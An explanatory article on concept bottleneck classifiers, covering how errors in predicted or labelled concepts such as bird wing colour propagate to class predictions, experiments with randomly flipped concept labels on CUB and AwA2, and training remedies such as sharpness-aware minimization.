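# Concept bottleneck models when the concepts are noisy or wrong, and how uncertainty about concepts can guide predictions

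## How a concept bottleneck model decides and where its errors come from

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning classifier that works in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it first estimates properties that a person can understand, called concepts, such as whether the bird has striped wings, a hooked beak or a white belly. It then predicts the species from these concepts alone. The concepts form a bottleneck because the photograph can affect the prediction only through them.

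Most image classifiers compute their answers through millions of internal numbers that people can't interpret, which leaves little to inspect when an answer seems wrong. With a concept bottleneck model, a user can read the list of concepts, find the wrong one and change it. But the model's reliance on these concepts is also its weakness. The second step doesn't use the photograph, so it can't check the concepts against it, and an error in a concept passes into the answer.

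By 2009, before concept bottleneck models had that name, researchers had built classifiers on human-chosen attributes for faces and animals, but neural networks that learn straight from input to answer soon beat them on accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its modern form. They start from an ordinary neural network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a penalty during training for every concept the network gets wrong. They tried this on bird photographs and on knee x-rays, where concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space lead to a severity grade for arthritis. The field then grew quickly. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), includes two works from 2020, two from 2021, six from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. Much of the evidence concerns birds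 because more than 80% of the papers deal only with images.

### Two predictors in a row

Write x for the input, c = (c₁, …, cₖ) for its k concepts and y for its class. The concept predictor g turns the input into k numbers, ĉ = g(x), which one can read as the probability that each concept is present. The class predictor f turns those numbers into an answer, so the whole model is

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

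The concept predictor is usually a large image network. The class predictor is usually small, often a single linear layer that gives every concept a weight for every class, so a person can see how much each concept counts. As Knab and colleagues point out, this design assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input about the class, but few concept lists are that complete.

A zebra shows how an error travels. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the animal to explain the model: change "has stripes" from yes to no, leave the number of legs alone, and the answer can move from zebra to horse. To put (invented) numbers on this, suppose that the model has to choose between those two animals and that only stripes matter. Let p be the predicted probability of stripes, and let the class predictor compute the score

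s = 4p − 2,

which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns into a probability of zebra. With p = 0.9 the score is 1.6 and the model gives zebra 83%. Now the same zebra stands in deep shade and the concept predictor returns 0.2. The score falls to −1.2, zebra gets 23%, and the answer is horse. The class predictor did exactly the same arithmetic both times.

In a linear class predictor, an error of size e in a concept with weight w shifts the score by w × e, which in this example is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. A large error therefore has little effect if the concept's weight is near zero, but a modest error in a heavily weighted concept can change the predicted class.

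An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a value that a person supplies and recomputes the answer. If someone looks at the shaded zebra and sets stripes to 1, the score rises to 2 and the probability of zebra rises to 88%, without retraining. Koh and colleagues simulated this on the knee x-rays by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. An intervention changes only a number inside the model, so it helps only to the extent that the person is right.

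### Three ways to train the model

Training needs examples that carry both a class and a full set of concept labels. With L_task for the penalty on a wrong class and L_concept for the penalty on a wrong concept, Koh and colleagues compared three schemes, each of which minimises a sum over the training examples:

- Independent training fits f to the recorded concepts, minimising Σ L_task(f(c), y), and separately fits g, minimising Σ L_concept(g(x), c). The two parts meet only when the model goes into use.
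- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to its outputs, minimising Σ L_task(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both parts at once, minimising Σ [L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_concept(g(x), c)]. The number λ, which is greater than zero, sets the price of a concept error relative to a class error.

As λ shrinks towards zero, joint training turns into ordinary training that ignores the concepts. As it grows, joint training approaches the sequential scheme.

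The choice of training method affects how the model handles wrong concepts. An independently trained class predictor is fitted only to recorded concepts, not to the imperfect predictions it receives in use. On the x-rays, it does worse than the others when nobody intervenes, but better once a person has corrected every concept. With sequential training, the class predictor f can learn a smaller weight for a concept score, such as the one for "striped wings", if it is unreliable. Joint training can also adjust the concept scores themselves to improve the class prediction. This helps accuracy but also allows leakage, where concept scores carry information about the class beyond what their names mean.

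Koh and colleagues' bird results follow this pattern fairly well. The concept models misidentified the species in 24.0% of cases under independent training, 24.3% under sequential and 19.9% under joint, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the x-rays, they did as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. But substituting the true concepts into a joint x-ray model trained with a very small λ made its answers slightly worse. Its units were still labelled with the concepts, but their values no longer matched the concepts closely enough for a correction to help.

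Intervening is less straightforward in the sequential and joint bird models because their class predictor receives raw scores instead of probabilities, and no "true" raw score exists. Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of its training scores if the concept was present and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. They suspected that this workaround partly explains why interventions worked less well on those models.

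Under independent training, the concept predictor g and the class predictor both learn directly from the concept labels, so a false label distorts both. Under sequential training, a false label affects the class predictor only through what g has learned.

### Birds, animals and faces

Most experiments use one of three image datasets, and how each dataset's concepts were labeled determines what counts as correct in the results.

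The most common dataset is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. According to its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, its 312 yes-or-no attributes came from an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups (belly colour, for instance, has 15 choices). Each photograph has labels from one crowdworker, who was not a birding expert. The worker also recorded how certain the labels were, on a scale that *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes as running from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely).

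These labels are noisy. For the same species, some workers labeled the belly red and others rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues replaced the individual labels with a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which left 112 concepts. Later work on concept bottleneck models generally uses this processed version.

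The vote cancels many individual mistakes but introduces a different kind, because each photograph now gets the labels of a typical member of its species. A bird photographed from behind can still be labeled as having a white belly, and a brown female is labeled as having black wings if most photographs of her species show black males. Koh and colleagues considered the approximation mostly true for this dataset, but noted exceptions for hidden parts and for differences between the sexes and between young and adult birds.

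*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) compares the crowdworkers' original labels with the voted ones and finds that 82.5% agree over all the concepts. For 17 attributes, it also measures agreement only on photographs of species that have the attribute according to the vote, where it is just 57.5%. A disagreement can mean either that the crowdworker made a mistake or that the species label is wrong for that photograph, so neither figure is an error rate for the voted labels. Experiments that report results on "clean" CUB labels use "clean" to mean consistent with the vote.

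High concept accuracy on CUB does not show that a network detects individual features such as wings or beaks, because all photographs of a species share one list of concepts. A network could score perfectly by recognising the species and reproducing its list.

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) goes further. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced it with 37,322 web images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. *VL-Taboo* (2022) notes that AwA2 has attribute labels only for each class, whereas CUB also has them for each image. Every zebra image in AwA2 therefore has the same attribute labels, including those for parts of the animal outside the frame.

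*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) describes CelebA as 202,599 face images of 10,177 people, with 40 true-or-false attributes such as grey hair or wearing a hat. Each image has its own labels, which came from a professional labelling company. The dataset's creators did not explain how the company worked or how accurate it was.

### Where a wrong concept comes from

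Human labelling mistakes are the most familiar source of error, and researchers have measured them best on CelebA. Wu and colleagues had two people label the same 1,000 images independently. The two labellers disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 images and about high cheekbones on 512, about as many as coin tossing would produce. Agreement was hardly better for pointy nose and oval face. It is doubtful that concepts like these have a correct label. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement.

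Even for those 12, the team found many errors in the labels that come with the dataset. By the team's standard, 43% of the faces marked bald were not bald, while only 0.4% of those marked not bald were wrong. For "no beard", 39% of the "false" labels were wrong, compared with about 1% of the "true" ones. Across all attributes, a separate human check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) put the accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%. Real label errors are thus lopsided and differ greatly from concept to concept, a pattern that experiments don't reproduce when they flip every label with the same probability.

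Some concept labels are assumed without anyone checking the image for the feature. In the knee x-ray data, radiologists recorded most of the concepts only for patients who had shown signs of arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. For all other patients, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zero, meaning that the feature was absent. This is probably right for most healthy knees.

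A correct label can also become wrong during training. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point to a routine step in training almost every image model. The training program randomly crops, flips and recolours each picture to add variety to a limited collection, but leaves the labels unchanged. If a crop removes the tail, the model receives a picture without a tail that is still labelled "forked tail". A similar mismatch may explain why 56% of the CelebA faces labelled as wearing a necklace failed the check by Wu and colleagues, who viewed cropped faces and suspected that the original labellers had worked from the full images.

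Some concept labels come from models rather than people. Annotating a hundred concepts per image is expensive, and Knab and colleagues describe a large group of newer models that avoid this cost by having a language model propose the concepts and a vision-language model decide which images show them. The vision-language model, such as CLIP, scores how well a text matches a picture. The same technique can fill gaps in a human-made dataset. *VL-Taboo* used it to find which of AwA2's class attributes fit a given picture, keeping those whose text scored above a cut-off, about 20 per class on average. Any systematic errors the labelling model makes are passed on to the training data of the model that learns from its labels.

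Good labels do not help when the input itself is unclear. A blurred photograph or a hidden beak leaves the concept predictor with little to go on. Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem, because there the evidence can be in plain view. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that, during training, each species always appeared in one kind of place, and then shuffled the places for the test. The models got about 7% of concepts wrong, roughly twice the rate on ordinary CUB photographs. (They still coped better than an ordinary network, which misnamed 63% of the birds against their 48% to 50%.)

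In a harsher test, Bader and colleagues generated 38,400 realistic images in which a familiar species has one feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An independently trained concept bottleneck model that was right on 96.7% of the concepts in CUB's own test photographs detected the new feature only 40.8% of the time. The best concept-based model they tried reached 45.7%, and people reached 94.0%. They think the models infer the concepts from the species instead of finding them in the image, a shortcut that CUB's uniform labels permit. The images being synthetic may explain some of the drop, although it did not stop people from recognizing the features. CLIP and related models, choosing among the options within a feature group, detected the new feature at most 46.8% of the time. Large-scale pretraining had therefore not removed the problem, and using such a model to label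 concepts can pass it on to a bottleneck model trained on those labels.

The last source of error is the person who intervenes. Experiments usually substitute the recorded concept label, as if the person were always right and sure. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, object that a doctor may be unsure whether a lung lesion is present, and that a birder cannot report the colour of a tail that is out of sight. The standard procedure still replaces the model's estimate with the person's answer. In the zebra example, a person who mistakes the animal for a horse and sets stripes to 0 lowers the probability of zebra from 83% to 12%, which is further than the concept predictor's own mistake lowered it. Koh and colleagues called their CUB intervention results optimistic partly for this reason.

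The remedy for an error depends on when it enters. Bad labels and bad crops in the training data cause the concept predictor to repeat the same mistakes on every similar input, so they have to be fixed in the data or during training. A hidden tail affects only one prediction, and a class predictor that accounts for uncertainty about the concepts, or a person who rechecks the image, might still get the class right.

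### How small errors add up

A concept bottleneck model can get several concepts wrong per image even when its concept accuracy looks high. Park and colleagues measured 96.5% concept accuracy on CUB with clean labels, and 85.4% after flipping 40% of the concept labels used in training. With 112 concepts per photograph, that is an average of about 4 wrong concepts per image with clean labels (112 × 0.035) and about 16 with the flipped labels (112 × 0.146).

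If errors struck each concept independently, only about 2% of photographs would have a perfect list even in the clean case (0.965 multiplied by itself 112 times is 0.018). Yet the clean model named the right species 74.3% of the time. This is partly because the concepts overlap, so the model can still name the right species with a wrong wing colour if the beak, crown and belly are right. The errors probably also cluster. A photograph that resembles the wrong species would pick up many of that species' concepts at once, while many other photographs would have few errors or none. We therefore can't infer much about any single image from an average of four wrong concepts, or tell whether the wrong ones carry large weights.

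The percentages also overstate how well the models recognize concepts, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues give an average ratio of about one positive label to nine negative, so a predictor that always answered no would score around 90%. Bader and colleagues tested something close to such a predictor, a set of networks with one for each concept. It found the changed feature in only 0.39% of their synthetic images but still scored 79.4% on CUB's concepts. The baseline for concept accuracy on this dataset is therefore probably between 80% and 90%, rather than 50%, and 85.4% falls inside that range.

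Koh and colleagues also derived a formula for how noise in the concepts erodes the value of a bottleneck, in a case simple enough to solve. Suppose that the input consists of d numbers, that the k concepts are linear functions of it plus random noise with variance σ_C², and that the target is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². Compare the independent bottleneck with a model that skips the concepts, and count only the error that a perfect fit would avoid. With very many training examples,

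(excess error with the bottleneck) / (excess error without it) ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts and 1,000 input numbers, the bottleneck's excess error is at most 1% of the other model's if the concepts carry no noise. The limit rises to about half if the concepts and target are equally noisy, and to 90% if the concepts are nine times as noisy, which leaves little guaranteed advantage. The formula is for linear regression, so it can't be used to predict results on CUB, which involves photographs and flipped labels. But it does show that the benefit of a bottleneck depends on the concepts being less noisy than the target.

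### Entropy and calibration

Nobody can recheck 112 concepts for every image, so it would help to know which ones are doubtful. The usual measure is entropy. For a yes-or-no concept with predicted probability p it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 at p = 0.5, where the model gives equal probability to the concept being present or absent, and 0 when p is exactly 0 or 1. The prediction of 0.9 for the zebra's stripes has an entropy of 0.47, and the mistaken prediction of 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72, so a rule that sends the most uncertain concepts to a person would send the mistake first.

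However, entropy depends only on the probability the model outputs. That probability can be trusted only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its predictions turn out right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the animals to which it gives a 0.9 probability of stripes have them. If it is overconfident, the figure might be only 70%. Park and colleagues, who use entropy to choose which concepts to correct, list good calibration among the assumptions of their method and warn that it may fail where data are scarce or very unbalanced. If the concept predictor had returned 0.02 for the shaded zebra instead of 0.2, the answer would have been more wrong, with zebra at 13%, but the entropy would have dropped to 0.14, so a search for uncertain concepts would have missed the one that needed correcting.

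## What happened when concept labels were flipped at random

To measure the harm from wrong concept labels, Park and colleagues randomly flipped a known share of the usual labels for CUB's birds and AwA2's animals, then trained a concept bottleneck model on the altered data.

At a noise rate of 10%, each yes-or-no concept label had a 10% chance of being flipped, independently of the others. The rates ran from 0% to 40%; at 50%, the labels would be random. The concept predictor was InceptionV3, an image network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and the class predictor was a single linear layer. The main experiments used independent training, so both predictors were trained on the flipped labels. Each result is an average over three runs.

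Even a low noise rate changes many labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that 80% of concepts in CUB are absent, so a typical bird has about 22 of the 112. Flipping 10% of the labels at random removes about two of those and adds about nine that the bird does not have. Flipping 40% removes about nine and adds about 36, so more of the concepts labeled as present are false than true.

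### From 74% of birds to 4%

| Noise rate | CUB concept accuracy | CUB task accuracy | AwA2 concept accuracy | AwA2 task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

The concept accuracies must refer to unflipped test labels, because the CUB model reached 85.4% and no predictor could match more than about 60% of labels that are flipped at random 40% of the time.

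On CUB, a 10% noise rate lowered task accuracy by 16.6 points, and a 30% rate lowered it by 51. At 40%, the model classified 4% of the birds correctly, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. Concept accuracy fell by only 11 points over the same range, but always answering "absent" would score about 80%, and the model went from about 16 points above that baseline to about 5.

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), a study of pain in sheep's faces, shows that overall concept accuracy can also make a useful model look bad. Its concept model scored 80.1%, below the 86.9% from always predicting the most common state. But when every state was given equal weight, the model scored 56.3% and the constant prediction only 42.9%.

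AwA2's task accuracy was much more robust to noise than CUB's. It had fallen by 9.4 points at a 30% noise rate and collapsed only at 40%. AwA2's concept accuracy barely changed and was lower than CUB's at every noise rate, yet its task accuracy was far higher from 10% noise onwards. Average concept accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of task accuracy.

The difference between the datasets may come from the number of examples. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, while AwA2 has about 750 photographs per animal in total, and random flips cancel out better over many examples. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that image networks can cope with almost any amount of label noise if they have enough correct labels, and that the number they need grows slightly faster than the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones. AwA2 may also be easier because it has only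 50 classes to tell apart. Park and colleagues' experiments do not separate these two explanations.

They also measured how well the network's internal representation of each concept matched the true concept, using the concept alignment score. On CUB, the score fell from 84.3% without added noise to 71.8% at a 20% noise rate and 58.4% at 40%. On AwA2, it fell from 76.4% to 75.0% and 68.5% at the same noise rates. In plots of the CUB network's representations, birds with and without blue upperparts formed separate clusters when the labels were clean, but the clusters merged as the noise increased.

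### Why wrong species names did little harm

For comparison, Park and colleagues corrupted the species names at the same rates, replacing names with others chosen at random. They trained models with wrong concepts only, wrong names only, and both. Wrong concepts alone did almost as much damage as both together, while wrong names alone did little damage.

They give two reasons. A single linear layer has little capacity to memorise wrong names, and most of the learning happens in the concept predictor, which still predicts concepts well when only the names are wrong.

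The set-up also limited the harm from wrong species names. Independent training gives the concept predictor no species names, so wrong ones cannot affect it. For the class predictor, the majority vote gives all 30 or so training photographs of a species the same list of 112 concepts. At a 40% noise rate, about 18 of these photographs keep the right name, and the other 12 are scattered over 199 wrong names. The right name is then about 300 times as common as any particular wrong name. For a concept label at the same noise rate, the right value is only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one.

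There is a theorem behind this contrast. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) considers loss functions that are symmetric, meaning that the penalties for all k possible labels always add up to the same constant. If labels change uniformly at random at a rate η, training with such a loss still has the same best solution as training on clean labels, provided that

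η < (k − 1)/k.

The noise limit is 50% for a yes-or-no concept and 99.5% for 200 species. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about Park and colleagues' models, because the usual cross-entropy loss is not symmetric. But it does suggest that 40% noise is close to the limit for concepts and far below it for species names, and that the same noise rate is therefore not equally difficult for both.

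A bottleneck can protect against wrong class labels even when there are few classes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this on generated puzzle boards of handwritten digits, where a board is valid only if it satisfies every constraint. When 30% of the class labels in the training data were flipped, an ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy and a concept bottleneck model lost about 5. When the researchers gave the bottleneck model's class predictor the known rule instead of having it learn one, the model lost no accuracy.

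### The concepts that failed

The flips hit every concept at the same rate, but the damage was far from even. For each concept, Park and colleagues compared accuracy with and without added noise:

Δaccᵢ = accᵢ(clean) − accᵢ(noisy).

They call a concept susceptible if its accuracy drops by more than the average across all 112 concepts. About 23% of the concepts qualified. The model predicted susceptible concepts correctly 66.5% of the time at a 20% noise rate and 39.6% at 40%. Its accuracy on the other concepts was 99.0% and 98.6%. Mostly the same concepts were susceptible when the team repeated the experiment with different random flips, so chance in which labels were flipped does not explain the difference.

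An accuracy of 39.6% on a yes-or-no question is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. This could be explained if the figures come from looking at one species at a time, as in Park and colleagues' analysis of Le Conte's sparrow, and if noise makes the model predict "absent" too often. The model would then be mostly wrong about the features a species has and almost always right about those it lacks. The share of concepts that are susceptible, 23%, is also close to the share that a CUB bird has, about 20%. Park and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but if this explanation is correct, most susceptible concepts are features the species has, and the damage consists largely of the model missing them.

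Their own explanation is partly that some concepts are more ambiguous than others, which they did not test, and partly that noise drowns out rare concepts. The second part is easy to check with arithmetic. If a share p of the photographs really has a concept, then after flipping at rate γ the share labelled "present" is

(1 − γ)p + γ(1 − p).

Each of the rarest concepts in the processed CUB data belongs to ten of the 200 species, so p, the share of photographs with the concept, is about 5%. With 10% noise, 14% of photographs are labeled "present" for such a concept, and about a third of those labels are true. With 40% noise, 41% are labeled "present", and only 7% of those labels are true. At the same noise level, 60% of the "present" labels would be true for a concept that half of the birds have. Park and colleagues found that at 40% noise most concepts occurred about 2,000 times in the training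 labels, so common and rare concepts appeared almost equally often.

Koh and colleagues gave "present" labels extra weight so that the network would not simply learn to predict "absent" for rare concepts, and Park and colleagues kept this weighting. It does not help when labels are flipped at random, because false "present" labels get the extra weight as well as true ones.

In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the class predictor all came from the susceptible quarter. This may be because the susceptible concepts are mainly features that the bird has, which are natural ones to identify it by. The predictor's reliance on these concepts explains how a small fall in average concept accuracy could cause a large fall in task accuracy. Correcting a single highly susceptible concept raised task accuracy by around 10 points at noise rates of 20% and 30%, which is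 some direct evidence that these concepts matter.

### How the class predictor went wrong

Label noise changed the weights given to concepts. With clean labels, the five most influential concepts for Le Conte's sparrow included white upperparts and a grey back. At 20% noise, the five stayed in mostly the same order of importance. At 40%, a grey back and a yellow upper tail had very little weight, an orange upper tail counted against the species, and irrelevant features had gained large weights. Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern for Brewer's blackbird.

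A rough calculation suggests why this happened so abruptly. For a species with 30 training photographs and 90 absent concepts, random flips at a 20% noise rate would mark practically none of the absent concepts as present in more than half of the photographs. At 30%, this would happen to about one concept for every two species, and at 40% to about nine concepts per species. A class predictor fitted to those labels would probably give weight to features that the bird never had.

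That can't be the full explanation, because AwA2 has enough photographs to average out most of the flips, and its task accuracy still halved at 40%. A mismatch between the two predictors may be part of the cause. An ideal concept predictor trained on labels with a 40% noise rate would give every present concept a probability of 0.6 and every absent concept 0.4, because those are the probabilities of seeing a "present" label. But the independently trained class predictor learned from zeros and ones. In the earlier zebra example, a stripes value of 0.6 instead of 1 lowers the probability of zebra from 88% to 60%. With 50 or 200 classes, compressing the values like this could easily change which class gets the highest probability.

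Sequential training can be used to test this because it trains the class predictor on the concept predictor's actual outputs. Park and colleagues trained sequential models with the same concept predictors as the independent ones, so any difference in accuracy comes from the class predictor. On AwA2 at 40% noise, task accuracy was 70.1% with sequential training and 41.9% with independent training. On CUB at 30% noise, it was 47.0% and 23.3%. The two methods performed almost equally well with clean labels in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, so nearly half of the 51 points that independent training lost on CUB at 30% noise seem to be due to how the class predictor learned.

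At 40% noise on CUB, sequential training raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 6.1%. The noise had badly damaged the class predictor, which identified only 53.1% of the birds even when given every correct concept. Accuracy fell from 53.1% to 4.0% when it used predicted concepts instead, so errors in those concepts also did great harm.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) tested this second kind of harm separately by leaving the trained model unchanged and moving up to half of the concept scores to the wrong side of 0.5 at test time. A linear class predictor was less robust to these errors than one that compares the whole list of concepts with a typical list for each class. The paper's explanation is that a single error is less likely to determine the prediction when whole lists are compared than when scores are combined in a weighted sum.

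### Other patterns of error and other models

Real labelling mistakes are rarely independent, so Park and colleagues tried other noise patterns on CUB. In what they call asymmetric noise, an error in one concept also affects the next concept on the list. In grouped noise, errors stay within a family of concepts such as wing colour, as they might if a labeller confused similar shades. At high noise rates, both lowered concept accuracy slightly more than independent flips did, but the overall decline was similar.

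They also tried correlated noise by changing the species names on some photographs and then corrupting the concepts only on those. They did this mainly to check whether a model's uncertainty still rises with susceptibility among the susceptible concepts, and it did. The experiment is less informative about how much such errors reduce accuracy.

Despite its name, the asymmetric noise does not reproduce the lopsided errors that Wu and colleagues found in CelebA.

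Changing parts of the model did not remove the problem. With ResNet-18, a smaller image network, CUB task accuracy fell from 69.1% without noise to 49.1% at 20% noise and 0.9% at 40%. With ViT-B/16, a transformer, it fell from 73.7% to 31.1% and 1.7% at the same noise rates. Replacing the linear class predictor with a two-layer network made performance slightly worse at every noise rate tested, perhaps because a more flexible predictor can fit more of the noise. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights, gave modest gains.

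The team then tested four later designs. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. An energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM) scores how well an input, a set of concepts and a class fit together. An autoregressive model predicts the concepts one at a time, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. A stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) learns how the concepts vary together. All four lost task accuracy as the noise increased. Their concept accuracies on CUB were as follows:

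| Model | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, independent training | 96.5% | 93.8% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| CEM | 94.7% | 87.6% | 79.2% | 69.8% | 60.0% |
| ECBM | 96.4% | 95.7% | 93.5% | 90.2% | 85.7% |
| Autoregressive | 95.1% | 87.4% | 79.1% | 69.8% | 60.0% |
| SCBM | 94.6% | 89.7% | 83.2% | 73.6% | 62.1% |

ECBM did best at most noise rates, and Park and colleagues think its energy-based design is the likely reason. But it also used a larger image network than the other three, ResNet-101 instead of ResNet-18, which could account for some of the difference.

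The CEM and autoregressive figures look odd because they almost equal 100% minus the noise rate. These networks may have memorised the flipped labels and repeated similar errors on new photographs. Alternatively, the test labels may have contained flips too, in which case even a perfect model would score 60% at a 40% noise rate. Both explanations fit the figures, so it would be risky to conclude that these designs recognise concepts less well than the standard one.

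Penaloza and colleagues ran a similar test with joint training on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, again flipping between 10% and 40% of the concept labels. Standard models lost a lot of task accuracy on CUB and CelebA but much less on AwA2, which agrees with Park and colleagues' results. CEMs lost less task accuracy than standard models, but on CUB and AwA2 they became much worse at ranking photographs with a concept above those without it. Probabilistic concept bottleneck models, which are designed to represent uncertainty about concepts, were extremely sensitive to the noise.

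### Random flips and real mistakes

These experiments show that random errors can ruin a concept bottleneck model, but errors in real labels may do more or less harm than random flips at the same rate. Penaloza and colleagues tried a slightly more realistic pattern on CUB, flipping more labels where the crowdworkers had recorded less certainty. They flipped 10% of the labels at the highest certainty level, 20% at the next, and so on up to 40%. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that about 55% of the labels have the highest certainty, so the average noise rate was probably between 15% and 24%. The standard joint model's task accuracy fell only about two points, from 75.3% to 73.3%. The CEM's fell from 80.0% to 70.4%, which is hard to reconcile with its resilience to uniform flips, although its results varied a lot between runs.

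Wrong labels can do even less harm on other data. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) trained models across several participants, each of which had labels for only some of the concepts. Corrupting 30% of the available labels lowered task accuracy by at most 3.2 points and concept accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 points, so the steep decline on CUB does not hold for all datasets. Wrong labels did more harm than missing ones, because a wrong label contradicts the evidence instead of only reducing it. This suggests that a labeller who can't see a bird's tail should leave the tail concepts blank instead of guessing.

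*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* tested the effect of real human mistakes by training one joint model on the crowdworkers' original labels for individual photographs and another on the voted labels. Task accuracy was 58.2% with the individual labels and 72.6% with the voted ones. The two sets disagree on about 18% of labels, so ordinary human labelling can also lower accuracy substantially. Part of the drop may come from correct labels, since a worker who doesn't mark a white belly because it is hidden in the photograph also removes a clue to the species.

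The workers also contradicted roughly a third of the "present" labels but only a seventh of the "absent" ones. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present and the vote marked it as absent, but absent concepts are about four times as common as present ones. Uniform flips do not reproduce this difference in rates. If the susceptible concepts are indeed mostly the ones that are present, real disagreement is concentrated on the labels where errors hurt the model most.

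In another respect, random flips are probably harsher than many real errors. The clean labels in both CUB and AwA2 are the same for every photograph of a class, so their pattern helps identify the class. Flipping labels separately on each photograph disrupts that pattern. An error that affects a whole species in the same way largely preserves it, because a class predictor can learn to associate a species with a "red" belly even if people would call the belly rufous. When Park and colleagues had ChatGPT write one list of concepts per species, many of its labels disagreed with the human ones, yet task accuracy fell by only 5.8 points. Consistent errors like these reduce species accuracy less, but a person who reads the concepts to understand the prediction still gets a wrong description of the bird.

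## Two training methods for wrong concept labels

Nobody can recheck every concept label, so researchers have looked for ways to make training less sensitive to the wrong ones. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which changes how training updates the model. Penaloza and colleagues developed Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), which changes the penalty for a wrong concept. Both methods leave the labels as they are and work without identifying the wrong ones.

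### Sharpness-aware minimization

Ordinary training looks for weights w, the numbers a network learns, that make the loss L(w) on the training examples as small as possible. At each step the program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced, instead minimises the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights:

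min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε).

Here ε is a change to the weights and ρ is the largest size it may have. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient at w and move a distance ρ in that direction, which is uphill: ε = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at w + ε, go back to w, and take an ordinary step with this second gradient: w ← w − η ∇L(w + ε), where η is the step size.

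This needs two gradients per update, so it roughly doubles the computation.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that one set of weights has a loss of 0.1, but a small change to the weights can raise it to 0.9. Another set has a loss of 0.2, and no small change raises it above 0.3. Ordinary training favours the first set, while SAM favours the second, which lies in a flat region called a flat minimum. Flat minima should resist wrong labels because memorising a wrong label means giving one photograph a different output from similar photographs. That probably takes finely tuned weights, which a small change would spoil, whereas the model should still recognise a pattern shared by many photographs after such a change.

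Foret and colleagues reported the first results for SAM with wrong class labels, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. SAM raised accuracy from 68.8% to 93.4% when 40% of the training labels were wrong, and from 26.2% to 77.9% when 80% were wrong.

### Small gains on birds and animals

The gains were much smaller when Park and colleagues used SAM on concept bottleneck models with randomly flipped concept labels. These are the task accuracies with independent training:

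| Noise rate | CUB, ordinary | CUB, SAM | AwA2, ordinary | AwA2, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 61.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 28.5% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 41.9% | 46.5% |

At 20% noise on CUB, SAM recovered about a sixth of the 24 points lost to the noise. At 40% it recovered almost nothing. It also improved results by 4.7 points with no added noise, so on CUB it looks more like a general improvement in training than a specific remedy for wrong labels. On AwA2 the benefit was larger at 40% noise than without noise, which fits a specific remedy better.

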